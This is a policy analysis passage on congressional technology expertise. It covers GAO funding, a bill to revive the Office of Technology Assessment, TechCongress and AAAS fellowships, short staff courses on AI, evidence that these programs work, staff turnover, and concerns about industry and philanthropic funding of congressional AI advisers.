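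For fiscal 2027, Brown asked for $860 million, which would support about 10 percent fewer staff than GAO had at the end of fiscal 2024. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 25 percent cut instead. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reported on November 13 that Senate Republicans had drafted a bill with the full $860 million. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, so the two chambers must agree by then or extend it. GAO has had no permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025.

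A separate technology office would stay out of this fight because it would not police the president's spending. But fewer members would notice if it closed than if GAO did, because GAO works for more than 90 percent of the standing committees.

### H.R. 10946

The new bill, H.R. 10946, would revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Takano, a California Democrat, introduced it with three other Democrats, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. Obernolte's support is a change from the 2022 and 2023 versions, which had only Democratic cosponsors. The 2022 bill had 31 cosponsors and the 2023 bill had 11, according to AIP's FYI, and neither got past its introduction.

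Will reported that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could work there for up to a year. The office would also report on important trends in science and technology and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work.

The bill specifies no funding. Supporters most recently asked for $6 million, while the R Street Institute letter of November 19 asks for $20 million. In 2019 GAO expected STAA, then growing toward 70 people, to cost about $15 million a year in pay and benefits. At that rate, $6 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and $20 million for about 90, though salaries have risen since.

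The main argument for the bill is independence. The letter's signers, who include Graves and Schuman, say Congress relies on companies and executive agencies for facts about the things it is supposed to check. They credit GAO and CRS with useful work but think the "culture, focus, and mission" of both agencies prevent them from replacing OTA. The Federation of American Scientists adds that lobbyists for AI companies are offering lawmakers their own draft bills. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Casten says he can judge energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

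Opponents can object, as in 1995, that the office would duplicate existing work. Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican who was in the House when OTA closed, told a 2019 hearing that many Republicans had considered it "duplicative of other resources." The objection is stronger now that STAA exists. The overlap looks worst for work due within two weeks, because CRS already answers simple questions in that time and STAA can comment on a draft bill in a day. Requiring the three agencies to coordinate would help them divide the work, but it would not be evidence that Congress needs a third agency.

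The visiting experts would add more. AI changes so fast that an engineer who was building models last year may know things that a career analyst does not. GAO can borrow people from universities and federally funded research centers, but the bill would also bring them in from industry. The risk is that someone on a year's leave from an AI company will soon go back to it, so Congress would need strict rules about which questions that person could handle.

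Wider access could matter even more. *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, from AIP's FYI, notes that the 2019 version of the bill would have let any member request an assessment. Takano describes the new office as a place where members could get feedback on their legislation. That could give the office more users than OTA had, but if fewer than 30 people had to answer questions from 535 members within two weeks, they would have little time for long studies.

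*Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a Harvard policy brief, recommends having both GAO's team and a new OTA, with different specialties. This arrangement would make the most sense if CRS kept the simple questions, GAO kept the audits, and the new office took on disputed technical matters such as the reliability of AI safety tests. The new office would need a budget much closer to $20 million than to $6 million.

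The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Its sponsors introduced it with about two months left in the current Congress, and it will lapse in early January unless both chambers approve it. No action on it had been reported by early December. Congress could also restart OTA just by funding it, because the 1972 act still stands, and the coalition wants the next Congress to do that without waiting for a new law.

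## How do the labs compare with TechCongress and other staff programs, and do any of them work?

Nonprofits already pay technologists to work on congressional staff for about a year, so Congress can get expert help without creating a new office. One of these fellows can help an office far more than sending an aide to six afternoons of classes, but most offices never get one. There is little evidence that either approach leads to better decisions. The most convincing evidence is that Congress has permanently hired about a quarter of the fellows from TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed technologists there since 2016.

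### A year in a congressional office

Travis Moore founded TechCongress after struggling with a cybersecurity bill as legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman. Nobody in Congress could answer Moore's technical questions. Asking a big tech company instead "made me deeply uncomfortable," Moore said (Bordelon, 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*).

In 2016, one of TechCongress' first two fellows worked on the privacy of health records for House Democrats and the other on cybersecurity for House Republicans, according to its *Meet the 2016 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. TechCongress welcomed 16 fellows in January 2026 (TechCongress, 2026). Its *Where They're Serving* lists placements for 15 of them: eight with Democrats, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee.

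Fellows spend their first three weeks learning how Congress works and how to write memos and oversight letters. They then interview with offices and choose one, where they report to a senior aide and do much the same work as other staff. TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* offered $96,750 for twelve months in 2026 to people with at least eight years' experience. *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, for early-career fellows, lasts ten months and offers $6,500 a month for 2027. Those ten months include training and interviews. In 2026 the interviews ran through February and March, so some early-career fellows may have had only seven or eight months in their offices.

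LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided TechCongress's first funding. The program now refuses corporate donations, and its *About Us* page says no funder supplies more than a quarter of its budget. Its backers include the Knight and Ford foundations. The Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* records a $200,000 grant in 2022, and the Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists grants of $450,000 each in 2023 and 2026.

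The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a much larger program for about 50 years. In 2023 it placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and federal agencies. That October it added a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows, five of whom had doctorates. They went to the Senate Banking Committee and five senators' offices, including those of Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who were helping lead the Senate's work on AI.

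### Other short courses

The closest of the Tech Labs' several competitors is a cybersecurity and digital policy course from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The course covers how software works and what companies want from government, and participants get four to eight readings before each session.

The *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy teaches a different subject. It uses case studies to show how a law can fail because the computer systems needed to carry it out do not work. That could help an aide who covers benefits or taxes more than a lesson on neural networks.

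The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* looks at AI "through a market-oriented lens" and warns about the "pitfalls of picking winners and losers." The Bipartisan Policy Center started AI 101 in 2024 with Google as its main sponsor. According to The Hill's *Bipartisan Policy Center to launch Google-backed 'AI 101' for Congress*, AI 101 was meant for aides who weren't necessarily working on AI bills.

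Stanford University and its Hoover Institution bring staff to California instead. Bolkan's *Stanford Hosts Cyber Bootcamp for Congressional Staffers* describes the third annual camp, in August 2017, which combined lectures with role-playing exercises. The speakers included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Stanford's AI institute now also runs a yearly camp for congressional staff.

| Course | Length | Places | Funder | Stated viewpoint |
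|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Labs | Six weekly sessions of two hours | Up to 25 per class at the Wilson Center | Open Philanthropy paid for much of the AI teaching at the Wilson Center | Nonpartisan |
| Atlantic Council | Six weekly sessions of two and a half hours, including lunch | Not stated | Craig Newmark Philanthropies | Nonpartisan |
| Georgetown | Six weeks, with sessions of two and a half hours | Not stated | Not stated | Bipartisan |
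| R Street Institute | Six weekly sessions of two hours, including a reception | Not stated | Not stated | Nonpartisan and market-oriented |
| AI 101 | Workshops in four parts, plus online material | Not stated | Google is lead sponsor | Independent of its funders |
| Stanford and Hoover cyber boot camp, 2017 | Three days | Nearly three dozen | Not stated | Not stated |

Most of the weekly courses offer about twelve hours of teaching, so the choice between them depends mainly on subject and viewpoint. R Street is open about favoring markets, which is useful because aides can then look for the other side elsewhere. A slant is harder to correct for in a course that presents itself as neutral.

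### Two weeks to judge a clause on chip exports

Suppose a senator has two weeks to decide whether to support a clause that bans selling China any AI chip above a certain processing speed. Speed alone is a poor measure of what a chip can do. A fast chip sits idle if its memory delivers data too slowly, and a buyer can link many slower chips together. A badly drafted limit could therefore block harmless sales and still let useful chips through.

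A Tech Labs graduate in the senator's office would have had one session on China and AI, and perhaps a Masterclass on chips. The graduate should be able to see on the first day that the clause's effect depends on how it defines speed, and should know which former instructor to call, but would not have enough training to choose the number in that definition.

A TechCongress fellow with the right background could compare the limit with the specifications of real chips, redraft the definition, and question Nvidia's lobbyists. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, points out in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts, but that its revenue strategy influences their views.

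But fellows with this background are scarce. Alexander Koch, an engineer who has worked on machine learning and embedded systems, covers export controls and chips for the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A senator's aide could call Koch for advice, but Koch's committee work would come first.

CRS could send a confidential memo within days covering the current export rules, earlier bills and the main arguments. A full GAO assessment would arrive about a year after the vote, but GAO's science team could comment on the draft in time. GAO's auditors might also know whether the Commerce Department has enough staff to enforce the ban.

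The aide should call both agencies on the first day and keep the second week for the wording. The lab training would help most at the start, when the aide has to decide what to ask, and a fellow would help most at the end, when somebody has to judge the answers. It is harder to determine whether the ban would slow Chinese AI, and the aide could not settle that in two weeks with any of this help.

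### What the programs can show for themselves

Alumni counts are the weakest evidence. Meridian's 1,500 graduates show that government staff wanted the labs, but the count doesn't measure how much they learned, whether they ever used it on a bill, or what they would have known without the class. The labs picked ambitious aides who had volunteered for extra lessons, and many of them would probably have read about AI anyway. When a course has more good applicants than places, the organizers could fill the last few seats by lottery and test everyone in the lottery a few months later. This would cost little, and a funder would learn much more from it than from another head count.

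Testimony is slightly better evidence because it describes particular effects. For example, one lab participant said the course had helped their office choose which AI bills to sponsor. But people who have taken a free course, or had a free employee for a year, tend to praise the program.

Programs also credit their fellows with legislation. TechCongress' *Our Impact* lists "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. IEEE-USA InSight, published by an engineers' association, suggests that a 2022 law creating an energy research foundation might never have passed without science and technology fellows. Such claims are almost impossible to check because so many members, aides and lobbyists work on a law. But TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* tells applicants that it is "honestly rare" for a fellow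 to pass legislation. Smaller claims are easier to believe, for example that fellows helped organize a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and helped draft a House report on tech monopolies.

Fully independent evaluations of these programs are hard to find. The closest is Shorr (2018), *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, which an outside consultant prepared for TechCongress. Shorr interviewed ten of the early fellows and seven of their supervisors, four Democrats and three Republicans. Seven of the fellows had gotten results through letters from members to agencies or companies, six had worked on hearings, and only two had worked on bills.

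Fellows and supervisors agreed that fellows were especially useful in private meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, because they could tell when somebody was bluffing. An ordinary aide can't easily do this. One fellow disagreed about the importance of technical skill and credited their own success to being "an activist more than a technologist."

Shorr acknowledges that the project did not look for weaknesses as a normal evaluation would. Advice on how TechCongress runs its program went into a separate, confidential report. The study can explain how fellows help, but it can't measure how much because it had no comparison group of offices without fellows.

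Hiring is the strongest evidence that a program works, because an office that has worked with a fellow for months must spend its own limited budget to keep them. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 130 fellows up to December 2025, of whom 35 became full-time congressional staff. Two of the five hired in 2025 cover export controls, including Rahul Hebbar at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, so the committee will still have someone who knows the subject after Koch's fellowship ends.

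TechCongress says that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the "public sector." It tells applicants that about a third stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in policy jobs. These figures are consistent only if "public sector" includes nonprofits. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could, and blamed tight staff budgets. The hiring rate may therefore understate how much offices valued their fellows, but it doesn't show that those offices made better decisions.

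A survey of congressional staff could show whether they find it easier to get expert help than before. The National Academy of Public Administration's 2019 study is a weak substitute because it reached few current staff and covered what Congress lacked, not whether these programs work.

### How turnover wears training away

When a trained aide leaves, the office loses the training. Suppose, for illustration, that a course trains 150 people a year and that a fifth of its graduates still in government leave every year. After ten years it would have 1,500 alumni, but fewer than 700 of them would still be in government. The number who remain depends heavily on the real departure rate, which a running total of alumni doesn't show.

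Some of the knowledge stays in government when aides change jobs. An aide who moves from the House to the Senate takes it along, and one who joins a federal agency may still use it. But aides who become lobbyists use it to lobby Congress.

Fellowships have the same problem, but worse, because they are designed to be temporary. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bordelon that tech fellows usually leave within a year or two, which makes it almost impossible for Congress to build up expertise. The 35 TechCongress hires are a partial answer, although some may have left since.

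High turnover is an argument for short, repeatable courses, since a new aide can take the next class. It is also an argument for written notes and permanent specialists, because both remain after a trained aide leaves.

### Who pays, and what they get

Critics worry that companies and wealthy donors are buying influence over the people who write the rules for AI. The AAAS group of 2023 lends some weight to that worry. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, suggested it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and helped raise the money. The fellows were in the Senate within three months. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the funding, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals paid the rest.

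AAAS answered that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked. Mundie said that good policy required talking to the people who build the technology. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, replied that most people would object if big banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison is fair because, although AAAS's safeguards would stop a company from choosing a friendly fellow, a fellow who hopes to work in the industry later can still see who paid.

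The dispute over Open Philanthropy, which also funded much of the Tech Labs' AI teaching, is more about ideas than profits. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places experts on emerging technology in government. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Heinrich, Rounds and Senator Todd Young. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI.

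Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would draw Congress toward speculative dangers and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. Some experts funded by Open Philanthropy supported licensing advanced AI, which Raji thought would protect the leading companies from competitors. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, one of those leading companies.

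Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Open Philanthropy said its funders had no financial motive and that strict rules would burden the biggest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to philanthropy. Heinrich's office said that the senator decided policy and that senior aides supervised the fellow.

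These replies answer the charge of self-interest better than the charge of steering the agenda. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," but that candidates did not need any particular worldview. A donor who helps recruit people with certain concerns can influence the agenda without telling them what to do once they reach the Senate. Still, the investigation documented access and shared interests, and did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a donor.

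Other sponsors have been more visible. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two tech fellows in House offices "presented by" Google and Facebook, though both companies said they had no say in choosing or placing the fellows. The cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase and Kraken are among the backers of a group that started a crypto fellowship for Capitol Hill while Congress was considering crypto legislation, according to Catenaa's *American Innovation Project Launches Crypto Fellowship for Capitol Hill*.

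Sponsored travel gives companies an even more direct route to staff. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin in May for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google and Nvidia. Four days after they returned, two House members published a draft AI bill that would stop states from passing new AI rules for three years, as the industry wanted. The timing looks bad, but much of a 269-page draft must have existed before the trip. The draft also required outside safety audits of large developers, although the nonprofit's parent organization had lobbied for voluntary standards. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) found that another group, whose members include many AI lobbyists, had paid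 for staff trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London.

Moore argues that fellows make Congress harder to lobby, and the supervisors who valued having a fellow in meetings with lobbyists support this. The value of a fellow also depends on who would advise the office otherwise. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described lobbyists teaching lawmakers and staff about AI with slides and briefing papers, because think tanks and universities were struggling to keep up. A fellow with no corporate funding is clearly a better source of advice than those lobbyists. A fellow partly funded by AI companies may be better too, but only if the office knows about the funding and keeps the fellow away from questions in which those companies have a direct stake.

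Congress could avoid much of the problem by paying for technologists itself. Hiring one for each of the 36 standing committees in the House and Senate at the TechCongress senior stipend would cost about $3.5 million a year before benefits. Congress could not match what AI companies pay, but TechCongress has found people willing to work for less, and most of them would like to stay.
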